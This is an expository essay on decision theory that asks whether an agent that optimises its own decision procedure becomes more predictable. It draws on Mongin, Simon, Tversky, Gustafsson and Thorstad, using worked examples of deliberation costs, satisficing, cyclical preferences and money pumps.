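# Does optimising one's own decision procedure make an agent's behaviour more predictable?

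## The question and the notions it uses

An agent can often choose how it makes decisions. A shopper can weigh up every purchase or keep to a weekly list, and a firm can recalculate its best output whenever its costs change or keep its output the same. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists and philosophers have argued about how to choose a way of deciding, mostly asking whether it makes sense to look for the best option when searching takes time and money. A related question is whether an agent that optimises how it decides, and not just its individual acts, becomes easier for others to predict.

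The economist Philippe Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives the example of a firm whose profit depends on the wage. The firm employs programmers to find the output that maximises profit, and it pays them the same wage as everyone else. The programmers' calculation leaves out their own pay, and once the firm counts that pay, a different course of action may be best.

Some invented figures show how. Suppose that a firm making q units a day can sell them at 120 − q dollars each, and that each unit takes one hour of labour at a wage of w dollars. Its daily profit is (120 − q)q − wq, which is largest when q = (120 − w)/2. At a wage of $20 the best output is therefore 50 units, for a profit of $2,500; at a wage of $40 it is 40 units, for $1,600. Now suppose that the firm has a custom of making 45 units whatever the wage. The custom brings in $2,475 at the low wage and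 $1,575 at the high one, so it costs the firm $25 a day either way. (The loss always equals the square of the distance from the best output, here 5 × 5.)

Let the wage change every morning, so that a calculation is good for one day only, and let the firm either keep to its custom or pay for the calculation. A calculation is worth $25, and its price is the programmers' hours times the wage. A firm that optimises only its output, and ignores what the programmers cost, makes 50 units at the low wage and 40 at the high one. If the firm also optimises the way it sets its output, what it makes depends on how fast the programmers are:

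| Programmers' time per calculation | Output at a $20 wage | Output at a $40 wage |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 50 | 40 |
| One hour | 50 | 45 |
| Five hours | 45 | 45 |

With one-hour programmers the calculation costs $20 on a cheap day, which is worth paying, and $40 on a dear day, which is not. (All this assumes that somebody at the firm already knows the calculation to be worth $25. Finding that out takes work too, and so may deciding whether to find it out, which is where the regress of decisions begins.)

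### Procedures, rankings and costs

A decision procedure is any method that takes an agent from its circumstances to an act. Examples are having the programmers solve for q and making 45 units every day. Dixon sorts the decision rules that economists ascribe to firms into maximising, satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) and habit. Real firms do use rules of thumb. The survey *Bounded Rationality in Industrial Organization* reports that the economists Hall and Hitch interviewed 38 business executives for a 1939 paper and concluded that the executives priced by a rule called "full cost" and did not think in terms of marginal cost and marginal revenue.

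Choosing an act, such as making 45 units today, is a base-level choice. Choosing whether to have the programmers calculate is one level up, because it is a choice about how to choose acts. A firm that asks how to decide whether to use the programmers has gone up another level, and nothing obvious stops it from going higher.

An agent optimises when it chooses an option that ranks at least as high as every other available option, on a ranking that is complete and transitive. If the firm's ranking is complete, then for any two outputs, such as 45 and 50 units, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the ranking is also transitive, a firm that ranks 50 units above 45 and 45 above 40 also ranks 50 above 40. A utility function represents such a ranking by giving better options higher numbers, as the firm's profit formula does. Mongin points out that the existence of a utility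 function does not show that the agent maximises it. Economists usually assume that it does, but this is a further claim about the agent's behaviour.

When the outcome of an act is uncertain, the usual quantity to maximise is expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), the economist John Conlisk recalls walking into a post while watching a bird. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that watching the bird has a utility of 10, hitting a post has a utility of −200, and the probability of hitting one is 1 in 100. Bird-watching while walking then has an expected utility of 10 − 2 = 8, so it was a good bet even though it turned out badly.

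Deliberation cost is the time, effort or money an agent spends on reaching a decision, such as the programmers' pay. Rational choice is a looser notion than any of these. Mongin takes it to be choice that is appropriate to the agent's aims and circumstances, or that rests on good reasons. It is disputed whether optimising always meets that description.

### What it is to predict an agent

An agent is predictable from its goal if an observer who knows its goal and its options can predict what it will do. Herbert Simon gives a simple example in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. It is easy to predict that someone offered either a quarter or a dime will take the quarter. The observer doesn't need to know how the person thinks to predict this, and learns very little about how they think by watching them choose.

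Prediction is harder in most cases. Ariel Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, notes that "the agent chooses what it thinks best" predicts nothing about a single decision, because an observer can say it of any choice afterwards. If the firm makes 45 units, the observer can say that it preferred to make 45. The claim becomes useful for prediction if we assume that the agent ranks any two options the same way whatever else is on offer, because its earlier choices are then evidence about later ones. So the observer has to learn the goal from something other than the choice being predicted. Even then, if two options are equally good and better than the rest, the goal does not determine which one the agent will take.

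An agent is predictable from its procedure if an observer who knows how it decides can forecast what it will do. For example, someone who knows that a shop adds 10 per cent to its costs can forecast a price of $55 for an article that costs the shop $50, without knowing the shopkeeper's goal. Sometimes the goal and the procedure give the same forecast. Rubinstein describes a consumer who always spends a fixed fraction α of their income on one good and the rest on another. The consumer may only be following a rule of thumb, but their purchases are exactly those of someone who maximises the utility function x₁^α · x₂^(1−α), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts bought. An observer can therefore forecast the purchases without knowing which description is true.

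An agent's behaviour can vary from day to day and still be predictable from its procedure. Langlois (2019) measures the orderliness of behaviour by its entropy, −Σ f log f, where f is the frequency of each pattern of acts. Entropy is highest when every pattern is equally common and lowest when the agents always follow one. By this measure, the firm that always makes 45 units has an entropy of zero, and a firm that makes 50 units on half its days and 40 on the other half has an entropy of log 2, or one bit. Yet an observer who knows the second firm's procedure and sees the wage each morning can always predict its output. Entropy in this form measures how varied behaviour is, and that variation makes behaviour hard to forecast only for an observer who cannot see what it depends on.

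Finally, an agent is predictable in result if an observer can forecast what it will achieve, though perhaps not which acts it will take to achieve it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines riding to the airport through a city he does not know, with a friend driving. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident of this, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. He does not need to know the route, or even where they started.

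Chess shows the difference between these senses of "predictable" most clearly. A novice playing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, knows exactly what Kasparov wants and can list every move he could make. The novice can predict that Kasparov will win, but not which move he will make next. The reason, Yudkowsky explains in *Expected Creative Surprises*, is that a player who could always predict Kasparov's moves could make those moves too, and would be at least as good as he is.

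This forecast rests on a belief about Kasparov's aim and skill, not on knowledge of his moves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a weak player assigns a probability to every move Kasparov might make in each position, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn the weak player is exactly as unsure of the computer's move as of Kasparov's, but he beats the computer easily and loses to Kasparov. When Kasparov makes a move that seemed unlikely, he has usually seen something the weak player missed, whereas the computer has usually blundered. The same uncertainty about moves is therefore compatible with opposite forecasts of who will win.

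Simon reports that psychologists had found that expert chess players seldom consider as many as a hundred branches of the tree of possible moves, draw on a large memory of familiar patterns, and stop searching when a move looks good enough. To forecast Kasparov's moves from his procedure, an observer would need to know the contents of that memory and his standard for "good enough", and would also have to predict his errors. As Yudkowsky says, that is a problem in psychology rather than in chess. A chess program that involves no randomness is easier to predict, because anyone with a copy and the same hardware can run the copy to find each move in advance, without understanding why the moves are good.

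*What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes the novice's position, usually called Vingean uncertainty, in which one does not know what an agent will choose but knows that its choices will achieve its goal. When two players are equally strong, however, the novice cannot predict the result either, even though both want to win and both play well. Vingean uncertainty is also relative to a domain. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board still knows that it will not reach out and overturn the board.

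An agent doesn't need much intelligence for its results to be predictable when its acts are not. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* objected with the example of a room thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, one can forecast the temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The objection seems right, and it means that an agent can be predictable in result without optimising anything, if its acts correct whatever would push the result off course.

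### Two opposed expectations

One might expect optimising to make an agent more predictable, because it removes everything about the agent except its goal. Simon calls behaviour "substantively rational" when it is appropriate to given goals within given conditions, and says it "depends upon the actor in only a single respect", namely those goals. For example, the cheapest diet that meets a stated nutritional standard at stated prices is the same whoever does the shopping. He also describes an experiment in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent X's and 30 per cent O's. The best policy is to guess X every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody does this. People look for patterns and guess X about as often as it appears, so they are right only 58 per cent of the time, and their guesses are as irregular as the sequence and harder to predict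 than an optimiser's. On this view, an agent that goes on to optimise its procedure should lose its remaining quirks too. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has similarly argued that self-improving machines would come to pursue their goals steadily.

The contrary expectation starts from deliberation cost. Conlisk writes the act of an agent whose deliberation is costly as X(T) = G(T, X*, X₀, u). Here X* is the perfect decision, X₀ is the rule-of-thumb decision the agent can make without deliberating, T is its deliberation effort, and u is a random disturbance, included because nobody knows beforehand where a line of thought will lead. As T grows, the act tends to move from X₀ towards X*. If each unit of effort costs C, an agent that optimises at this higher level picks the T that maximises its expected payoff minus CT. Unless C is zero or so high that the agent doesn't deliberate at all,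 its act is a mixture of rule of thumb, deliberation and noise. An observer who knows the goal and the circumstances can at best work out X*. The rest depends on things that are hard to see from outside, as the firm's output depended on the speed of its programmers.

People who expect optimising to make an agent less predictable usually add that simple rules make behaviour regular. The economist Ronald Heiner built a theory on this second idea in 1983, tracing predictable behaviour to the rules that agents follow when they cannot reliably tell which act is best. The two ideas are in some tension, because an agent that optimises its procedure may find that the best one is a simple rule, as the firm with the five-hour programmers does, and so become more regular by optimising.

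The answer may also depend on what "predictable" means. An observer who knows only that the five-hour firm wants profit, and who works out its best output each morning, will forecast 50 or 40 units and be wrong every day, while one who knows the firm's custom will be right every day. A third, who wants to know only whether the firm will make more than $1,500, can say yes without knowing its output.

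## Does optimising imply rational choice?

Economists usually model a rational agent as one that maximises a utility function. Mongin separates two claims that this practice conflates, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that anyone who chooses rationally takes an option at the top of their ranking (rationality implies optimising). The second is the converse, that anyone who takes such an option has chosen rationally (optimising implies rationality).

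If rational agents always optimise, an observer can predict what one will choose from its goal, except when options tie. If rational agents need not optimise, the observer also has to find out how the agent chooses.

Mongin attributes to Simon a "conciliatory account", in which optimising and satisficing are two models of rational choice. Which model is better depends on the circumstances, including how much the agent can remember and calculate, and Simon thought that satisficing could be the more rational strategy. So he denied that rationality implies optimising, but he still treated optimising as one form of rationality. Mongin thinks that Simon's own analysis gave him grounds to go further.

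Mongin grades choices by how much of the ordinary meaning of "rational" they satisfy. A choice is strongly rational in a given situation if every ordinary notion of rationality that comes to mind there calls for it, and weakly rational if at least one does. Taking Simon's quarter instead of the dime is presumably strongly rational. A single weakly rational choice that no optimiser would make is enough to show that a rational agent need not optimise. Showing that optimising can be irrational is much harder, because it requires a situation in which the optimal choice is not even weakly rational.

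### Cyclical choices

An optimiser's ranking has to be transitive. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no such ranking, because a utility function for these preferences would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), and no number is greater than itself. So if people can have good reasons for making cyclical choices, rationality does not imply optimising.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory fails to describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The three partners ranked as follows:

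| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Mongin reports that 21 of the others ranked the partners on one quality first and 24 traded the qualities off against one another. Ranking on one quality first still gives a complete and transitive ranking, so 45 of the 62 students chose as an optimiser might. May attributed the cycles to those students choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and beauty, and z beats x on beauty and wealth. Majority voting in a committee can produce the same kind of cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox.

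Seventeen of the 62 students chose in a cycle, only slightly more than the one in four expected if they had tossed a coin for each of the three choices. The psychologist Amos Tversky later listed May's study among several that had found no significant violation of transitivity. But coin-tossing would produce cycles in each direction equally often, and all 17 students' cycles went the same way, as May's explanation predicts. Mongin worries that May's questionnaire divided the partners into three qualities for the students, who might not have chosen in cycles if they had been free to think about the partners in their own way.

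Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, started from a decision rule and worked out which choices it leads to. An employer thinks intelligence far more important than experience, but he knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. He therefore treats two applicants as equally bright unless their scores differ by more than 3 points, and in that case hires the more experienced one. Mongin supplies numbers for the example. If we write each applicant's IQ first and years of experience second, the employer's preferences are

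(115, 7) > (117, 3) > (120, 0) > (115, 7).

The applicants with IQs of 115 and 117 are 2 points apart, and those with 117 and 120 are 3 points apart, so both pairs are ranked by experience. The applicants with 115 and 120 are 5 points apart, so they are ranked by intelligence. Neither ranking by one quality first nor ignoring differences too small to detect seems irrational. In another of Mongin's examples, a bather who can only feel temperature differences of 3 degrees or more is indifferent between baths at 17°C and 19°C, and between baths at 19°C and 21°C, but not between baths at 17°C and 21°C.

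Tversky points out that if an employer like this compares applicants in pairs and drops the loser each time, the order of the comparisons determines who gets the job. With Mongin's three applicants, the last one considered always gets the job, because whichever two the employer compares first, the third beats the winner. An observer who knows the rule and the order of the interviews can predict every hire, but one who assumes that the employer has a transitive ranking and tries to infer it from his past hires will fail.

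Tversky also showed that some people do choose in this way. He made up five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, and the expected winnings went up. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky picked eight students out of 18 because their first choices suggested that their preferences might be circular, and over five weeks each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six violated transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the better chance of winning in 85 per cent of choices between the first gamble and the last.

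In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants, and their choices were cyclical for 30.7 per cent of the triples of applicants. A model based on the employer's rule, fitted to the same choices, gives 30.2 per cent, while a transitive ranking with random slips gives 19.9 per cent. Tversky called the intransitivities in his experiments "systematic, consistent, and predictable". Since he selected the students and designed the options to produce cycles, his results do not show how common cycles are. The students did not notice their cycles, and some refused to believe it when told. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, still found systematic violations in an experiment designed to exclude three other explanations of apparent cycles. One of these explanations was that people respond differently when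 choosing between things than when valuing them.

Tversky doubted that this way of choosing was irrational. The employer in his example compares applicants one quality at a time and then decides how much the differences matter. The classical method is to give each applicant an overall score and compare the scores, which can never produce a cycle. Mongin sees several advantages in comparing quality by quality. If one applicant is better in every respect, the employer can see this without weighing anything. If not, it is still easier to compare two IQ scores than an IQ score with a year of experience, and the employer can leave the hard comparisons until he knows he needs them. Comparing quality by quality also resembles ordinary deliberation, in which people go through the arguments for and against in turn.

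The drawback is that cyclical choices are difficult to rule out. Tversky proved that when options differ in three or more qualities and the agent adds up the differences, its choices are sure to be transitive only if a difference twice as large always counts for twice as much. He thought rules that break this condition could still be good approximations to what a person wants, except in cases designed to exploit them. Mongin concludes that cyclical choices are at least weakly rational in a wide range of situations. He does not call them strongly rational, because that would require showing that transitive choices in the same situations are not even weakly rational.

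Mongin does not accept every alleged case of a rational cycle. In an example that Blyth published in 1972, three horses finish in an order that depends on the weather:

| Weather | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | A | B | C |
| Wet, but no rain | B | C | A |
| Dry | C | A | B |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. Then A has a 2 in 3 chance of beating B, B has a 2 in 3 chance of beating C, and C has a 2 in 3 chance of beating A. Blyth's rule is to prefer a bet on one horse to a bet on another whenever the first horse is more likely than not to beat the second. An agent who follows this rule has cyclic preferences, because it prefers a bet on A to one on B, a bet on B to one on C, and a bet on C to one on A.

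Mongin replies that Blyth has confused two kinds of contest. If the horses run in pairs, there are three separate races, and a bettor can back A in one, B in another and C in the third without paradox. If all three horses run together, a bettor should care which horse is most likely to win, not which is likely to finish ahead of one particular rival. Each horse has a 1 in 3 chance of winning, so a rational bettor is indifferent between them.

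The horses' finishing positions follow the same pattern as the qualities of May's marriage partners, but Mongin sees a difference. The bettor has probabilities for weighting each kind of weather, and would have to ignore them to follow Blyth's rule. May's students had no set way to weigh beauty against money. Mongin argues that if they thought the two incommensurable, it would have been irrational to change their choices just to avoid a cycle.

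### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclical preferences are irrational is the money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced in 1955. A university department can offer a candidate any of three jobs: a senior post at $50,000 a year (a), an intermediate post at $55,000 (b) or a junior post at $60,000 (c). The candidate prefers a to b and b to c, because the extra prestige makes up for the lower salary. But he prefers c to a, because an extra $10,000 makes up for the lost prestige.

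The head of department charges the candidate $25 to take b instead of c, then $25 to take a instead of b, then $25 to take c instead of a. The candidate is back with c and $75 poorer, and the head of department can repeat the same trades.

Mongin objects that even if the candidate looks only one step ahead, he will realise that he is about to give up b for a, so he has no reason to pay for b. The same reasoning stops him from paying at later stages. He might lose $25 a few times before he understands what is happening, but he will not go bankrupt. The argument that he will go bankrupt also assumes that he can put a price on each exchange, which some people with cyclical preferences may be unable to do.

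*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump. Suppose the candidate starts with a and knows that he will be able to exchange a for c, then c for b, then b for a at a cost of $25. He can reason backwards from the last offer. He would accept it, because he would rather pay $25 for a than keep b. Taking b at the second offer would therefore leave him with a and $25 less. He prefers c to that, so he would refuse the second offer. He can therefore accept the first offer, keep c and pay nothing.

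But foresight does not defeat every pump. Rabinowicz described one that works against agents who reason backwards, in *Money pump with foresight* (2000). It depends on an exploiter who persists. Such agents have to assume that they would still choose rationally, and still trust themselves to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find this implausible and present a pump that does not need it. Gustafsson's book sets out a pump of this kind, the Upfront Money Pump. For the job candidate, who again starts with a and knows the whole scheme in advance, it would go like this:

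1. He can pay $25 to keep a, and there are no further offers.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange a for b, and there are no further offers.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange a for c.

The candidate would accept the last offer if he reached it, because he prefers c to a. Refusing b would therefore leave him with c, and he prefers b to c, so he would accept b. So if he refused to pay at the start, he would end up with b. He prefers a to b, even after paying $25, so he pays. He has spent $25 on a job he already had and could have kept by refusing everything. Foresight makes him pay, and Mongin's reply does not help him. Foresight also makes him easy to predict for a head of department who knows his preferences and knows that he thinks ahead.

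The argument still needs some assumptions, which Gustafsson states. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that what an agent should choose at each stage depends only on what it can still get, so the candidate cannot escape just by having planned to refuse every offer. Gustafsson defends this against philosophers who think a resolute agent can stick to such a plan. The third is that a set of preferences is irrational if it would force the agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Because of this third assumption, Gustafsson does not claim that cyclical preferences are likely to have bad effects. Anyone who uses money pumps to forecast what advanced agents will be like would need to show that separately.

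People with apparently cyclical preferences can also say that an observer has misdescribed their options. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. The reason is that staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. Staying at home is then two different options, and there need be no cycle. Gustafsson points out that if we could divide up options however we liked, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This seems reasonable, but it means we have to make some judgements about what is rational before we can use a money pump to make others.

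### What an observer can infer from choices

Another way to argue that rationality implies optimising is to look for simple conditions that any reasonable person's choices should meet, and then prove that anyone who meets them is an optimiser. This is the approach of revealed preference theory, which describes an agent by a choice function h. For each set S of available options, h(S) contains the options that the agent finds acceptable when choosing from S. There is always at least one, and the agent could take any of them.

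Two conditions compare the choices from a set S with the choices from a larger set S′ that contains it:

- **Alpha**: if x is acceptable from S′ and is also in S, then x is acceptable from S.
- **Beta**: if x and y are both acceptable from S, and x is acceptable from S′, then y is acceptable from S′ too.

The economist Amartya Sen explains alpha and beta with sporting champions. Under alpha, a world champion from Pakistan must also be a champion of Pakistan. Under beta, if one of Pakistan's joint champions is a world champion, they all are. If h covers every possible set of options, it satisfies both conditions exactly when the agent always picks a highest-ranked option under some complete and transitive ranking. If the agent never finds more than one option acceptable, alpha is enough.

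A case adapted from Mongin shows what an observer can learn from these conditions. Suppose that an agent chooses b from {a, b} and c from {a, c}, and finds both options acceptable from {b, c}. (In Mongin's printed version, both a and b are acceptable from {a, b}, and then no choice from all three options satisfies both conditions.) Alpha rules out choosing a from {a, b, c}, because the agent did not accept a when the only alternative was b. That leaves b, c or both. Beta rules out accepting only one of them, because both were acceptable from {b, c}, so the observer can predict that the agent will find both acceptable from {a, b, c}.

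So an observer who knows that the agent optimises can work out exactly which options it finds acceptable, but this does not help to predict which one it will take. With alpha alone, the observer can predict that the agent will take b or c, and adding beta does not change that prediction. By contrast, someone with a strict cycle takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. Alpha then rules out all three options from {a, b, c}, so any choice this person makes from that set violates alpha. An observer who has seen every choice between two options cannot tell from them which of the three the person will take.

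Mongin thinks alpha is a much more basic requirement than beta. Someone deciding which of three jobs to apply for might find both jobs acceptable in every pair, but settle on just one when considering all three. This violates beta, but nothing seems wrong with it. Mongin suspects that beta appeals to us because it would be unfair to drop one of two equally good players from a championship, but there is no need to be fair to jobs.

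Satisfying beta also takes more work. An agent can save effort by comparing two options, keeping the better one (or either if they tie), comparing that with the next option and so on. In the case above, it might keep b from {a, b}, find b and c equally good, and finish with b alone. This takes only two comparisons, and the agent has to remember only one earlier winner at a time. To satisfy beta it would have to keep track of ties, and with many options the extra memory and calculation could be considerable.

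The conditions also assume that the agent can choose from every set. Suppose the job candidate finds both jobs acceptable from {a, b} and both from {b, c}, but cannot decide between a and c. A stronger condition, called congruence by the economist Marcel Richter, covers incomplete choices like these. It makes all three jobs acceptable from {a, b, c}, because b links a to c. Mongin objects that the observer has made this link, not the candidate. He accepts that earlier choices commit a rational agent in some sense, but not that an observer's inferences from them do.

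An agent that cannot compare two options is not the same as one that is indifferent between them. Gustafsson suggests that a small improvement to one option will decide the matter for an indifferent agent, but may not for an undecided one. If a paid another $25 a year, an indifferent candidate would take it, while an undecided one might still be stuck. An observer who mistakes indecision for indifference will therefore predict the wrong response to the pay rise. (Gustafsson does think that rational preferences have to be complete, but the simplest money pump against incomplete ones only permits the agent to lose money and does not force it to.)

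Mongin also considers a condition called path independence, due to Charles Plott. It holds when choosing in two rounds gives the same result as choosing in one:

h(h(S) ∪ h(S′)) = h(S ∪ S′).

A path-independent agent can divide its options into two groups, find the acceptable ones in each, and choose among those, with the same result as choosing from all the options at once. Every optimiser is path-independent, and every path-independent agent satisfies alpha, but neither converse holds. The bather can be path-independent without optimising. Suppose he likes warm baths but still can't feel a difference of 2 degrees. Out of baths at 17, 19 and 21°C, he rejects only the one at 17°C, because it is noticeably colder than the one at 21°C, and he gets the same result if he starts with any two of the baths. But he violates beta, because the baths at 17°C and 19°C are both acceptable when they are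 the only ones available, and only the one at 19°C remains acceptable when the 21°C bath is added.

Path independence is attractive if we think rational choice should depend only on the agent's external circumstances. For example, a consumer's purchases should depend on prices and income, not on which shelf they looked at first. But Mongin points out that a choice can also be rational because the agent deliberated well, and two good deliberations about the same options can reach different conclusions. On this second view, which is closer to Simon's, an observer would need to know how the deliberation went in order to predict the choice. Mongin therefore regards path independence as only weakly rational.

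Mongin concludes that cyclical choices and revealed preference theory count against the claim that rationality implies optimising, but do not show that optimising is ever irrational. A student who worked out how much money a given amount of beauty was worth, and ranked May's three partners accordingly, would have done nothing unreasonable. To challenge the claim that optimising implies rationality, Mongin turns to the resources that calculation uses, and to the infinite regress that begins when an agent tries to optimise the calculations too.

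## Good procedures that produce acts the agent would rank lower

An agent that weighs whether deliberating is worth the resources it uses can get into difficulty with only two levels, before any regress begins. The firm with the five-hour programmers is right not to pay for a calculation, so it makes 45 units even on days when 50 or 40 would have earned it more. Its best available procedure therefore leads to an output that it ranks below another.

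In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives a more everyday case. A traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four criteria. This is satisficing in its original sense, as a method of search. Early on she finds an excellent room for $100, but it is six miles away, so she moves on and eventually books a barely adequate room near the top of her price range.

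Suppose, to put invented figures on it, that a booking site lists three rooms in this order:

| Hotel | Price | Distance | Stars | Breakfast | Worth to her, minus the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | $100 | 6 miles | 4 | Yes | $90 |
| Station | $149 | 4 miles | 3 | Yes | $30 |
| Park | $125 | 4 miles | 3 | Yes | $55 |

She rejects the Lakeside, books the Station and never looks at the Park.

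Thorstad traces such choices to three features of satisficing. The traveller considers only whether a quantity crosses a threshold, so she treats rooms at $149, $100 and $1 the same. She ignores anything she has set no threshold for, such as a hotel's rewards programme. And she doesn't let a strength in one respect make up for a shortfall in another, so she would refuse a room without breakfast even if it saved her enough to buy the best breakfast in town.

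Satisficing may still be her best procedure. Suppose she values an hour at $25. Comparing every room in town takes two hours, or $50 of her time, while satisficing takes 12 minutes, or $5. If the comparison would on average find her a room worth $30 more to her, satisficing leaves her $15 better off on average. On this trip it cost her $60, the difference between the Lakeside and the Station.

The traveller's choice was worse on the details she had in front of her, whereas Conlisk's walk into a post was bad luck after a good bet. To see that the Lakeside was the better room, she would have had to weigh two extra miles against $49 and an extra star, which is the kind of work satisficing spares her.

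An observer who knew only her four thresholds and the order of the list would correctly forecast the Station, while one who knew only what each room was worth to her would forecast the Lakeside. The observer who knew the thresholds and the order could also forecast some odd responses. If the Station raised its price by $2, she would reject it and book the Park, and the price rise would leave her $25 better off.

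### Whether it can be rational to act irrationally

The economist Frank Knight accepted the apparent paradox, writing in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Thorstad thinks that most philosophers will want to avoid this conclusion. If rationality requires the traveller to book the Station, it is hard to see how the booking could be irrational.

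The philosopher Michael Slote proposed a lower standard, on which an act is right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. Satisficing then becomes a standard for judging the result rather than a way of searching, and the Station meets it. But Slote's view also permits a homeowner to sell at a satisfactory price when she could get more with no added delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how she could rationally turn down free money. He adds that people who learn that they have booked the wrong room, or borrowed too much, often want to undo what they did and don't usually insist that it was good enough. A person can satisfice without accepting Slote's standard. The traveller satisfices because it gives her the best results on average, but she would still rather have had the Lakeside.

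Simon avoided this problem by judging an act by the thinking behind it. He called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", and substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals. On this view, if it is rational to satisfice, it is rational to book whatever room satisficing leads to. According to Thorstad, most theorists of bounded rationality (the study of agents with limited time, information and ability to calculate) have followed Simon here.

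Thorstad objects that this forces us to give the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. His example is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People seem to get 10 cents by reading "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00" and subtracting.

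Three things here might be irrational: the answer, the reasoning that led to it, and the decision to let that reasoning go ahead without checking it. Thorstad defends the last. People who try the puzzle show signs of knowing that they may be wrong, so they are not simply inattentive. Anyone who decides when to check their own quick reasoning also has to balance the risk of letting mistakes through against the effort wasted on checking reasoning that was fine. The only way to let no mistakes through is to check everything, which would take too much effort. Thorstad also cites evidence that people mostly avoid the mistake when the puzzle has different numbers, which suggests that they do not let many such mistakes through.

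So the decision not to check may have been rational even though the reasoning and the answer were not. But if a rational decision makes the reasoning it allows rational, and rational reasoning makes the answer it produces rational, then "10 cents" is a rational answer, and a bet on 10 cents would be rational too.

A defender of Simon could reply that whether an act is rational depends only on the deliberation that directly produced it. Misreading the question is not appropriate deliberation, so the bet is irrational however sensible it was not to check. This reply seems to save Simon's definition as he worded it. But the defender must then explain why a good decision to satisfice makes the booking rational when a good decision not to check doesn't make the reasoning rational. The puzzle is a clearer objection to theories that apply the verdict on the highest-level decision to every level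 below it.

Thorstad himself proposes judging each level separately by a maximising standard, an approach he also applies to the regress of decisions. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational if no other way of deciding does. The two verdicts can differ because the time and effort of deliberating affect the value of a procedure but not the value of a room. The traveller was therefore rational to satisfice but irrational to book that room. Knight was right about the procedure but mistakenly extended the verdict to the act.

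The proposal can sound harsh. Thorstad imagines a mother so preoccupied with paying for food and electricity that she borrows too much, and her family is evicted. He thinks she allocated her attention rationally, but that her family can blame her for the loan, which must therefore have been irrational. Many people would excuse her because she thought as well as anyone could in her position, so the argument from blame looks weaker than the argument from the puzzle. Thorstad holds that how well someone deliberated usually deserves at least as much emphasis as what they did.

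The game theorist Robert Aumann draws a similar distinction. An agent is act-rational if it chooses the best act in its situation, and rule-rational if it follows a rule that does best on average across the situations where it applies the rule. The traveller is rule-rational but not act-rational. Aumann mainly wants to explain behaviour, whereas Thorstad mainly wants to evaluate it. Thorstad also asks whether satisficing is the best way to choose this hotel room, while Aumann asks whether it is a good rule for choosing hotel rooms in general. This difference matters to an observer when the stakes change. A traveller who picks her procedure afresh each time may compare every hotel before her honeymoon, but one who follows a general rule will still satisfice.

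### Foraging animals that choose in cycles

Biologists have found choices that look irrational in animals that natural selection should have made good at finding food. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, describe a study of rufous hummingbirds feeding from flowers whose nectar varied by different amounts. When the birds had two kinds of flower to choose from, they preferred the less variable one. When they had three, they preferred the one in the middle. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. (It also violates alpha, since the birds took the middle flower from three kinds but rejected it when the only alternative was the steadiest.)

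The birds may be making mistakes, or such choices may be the best ones available. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that a strategy that maximises an animal's fitness can lead it to choose in cycles. In their account, an option the animal is not taking now can still insure it against a run of bad luck later. For instance, an animal might try a rich but unreliable food source when it can fall back on a poor but reliable one, and avoid the rich source when it has no fallback.

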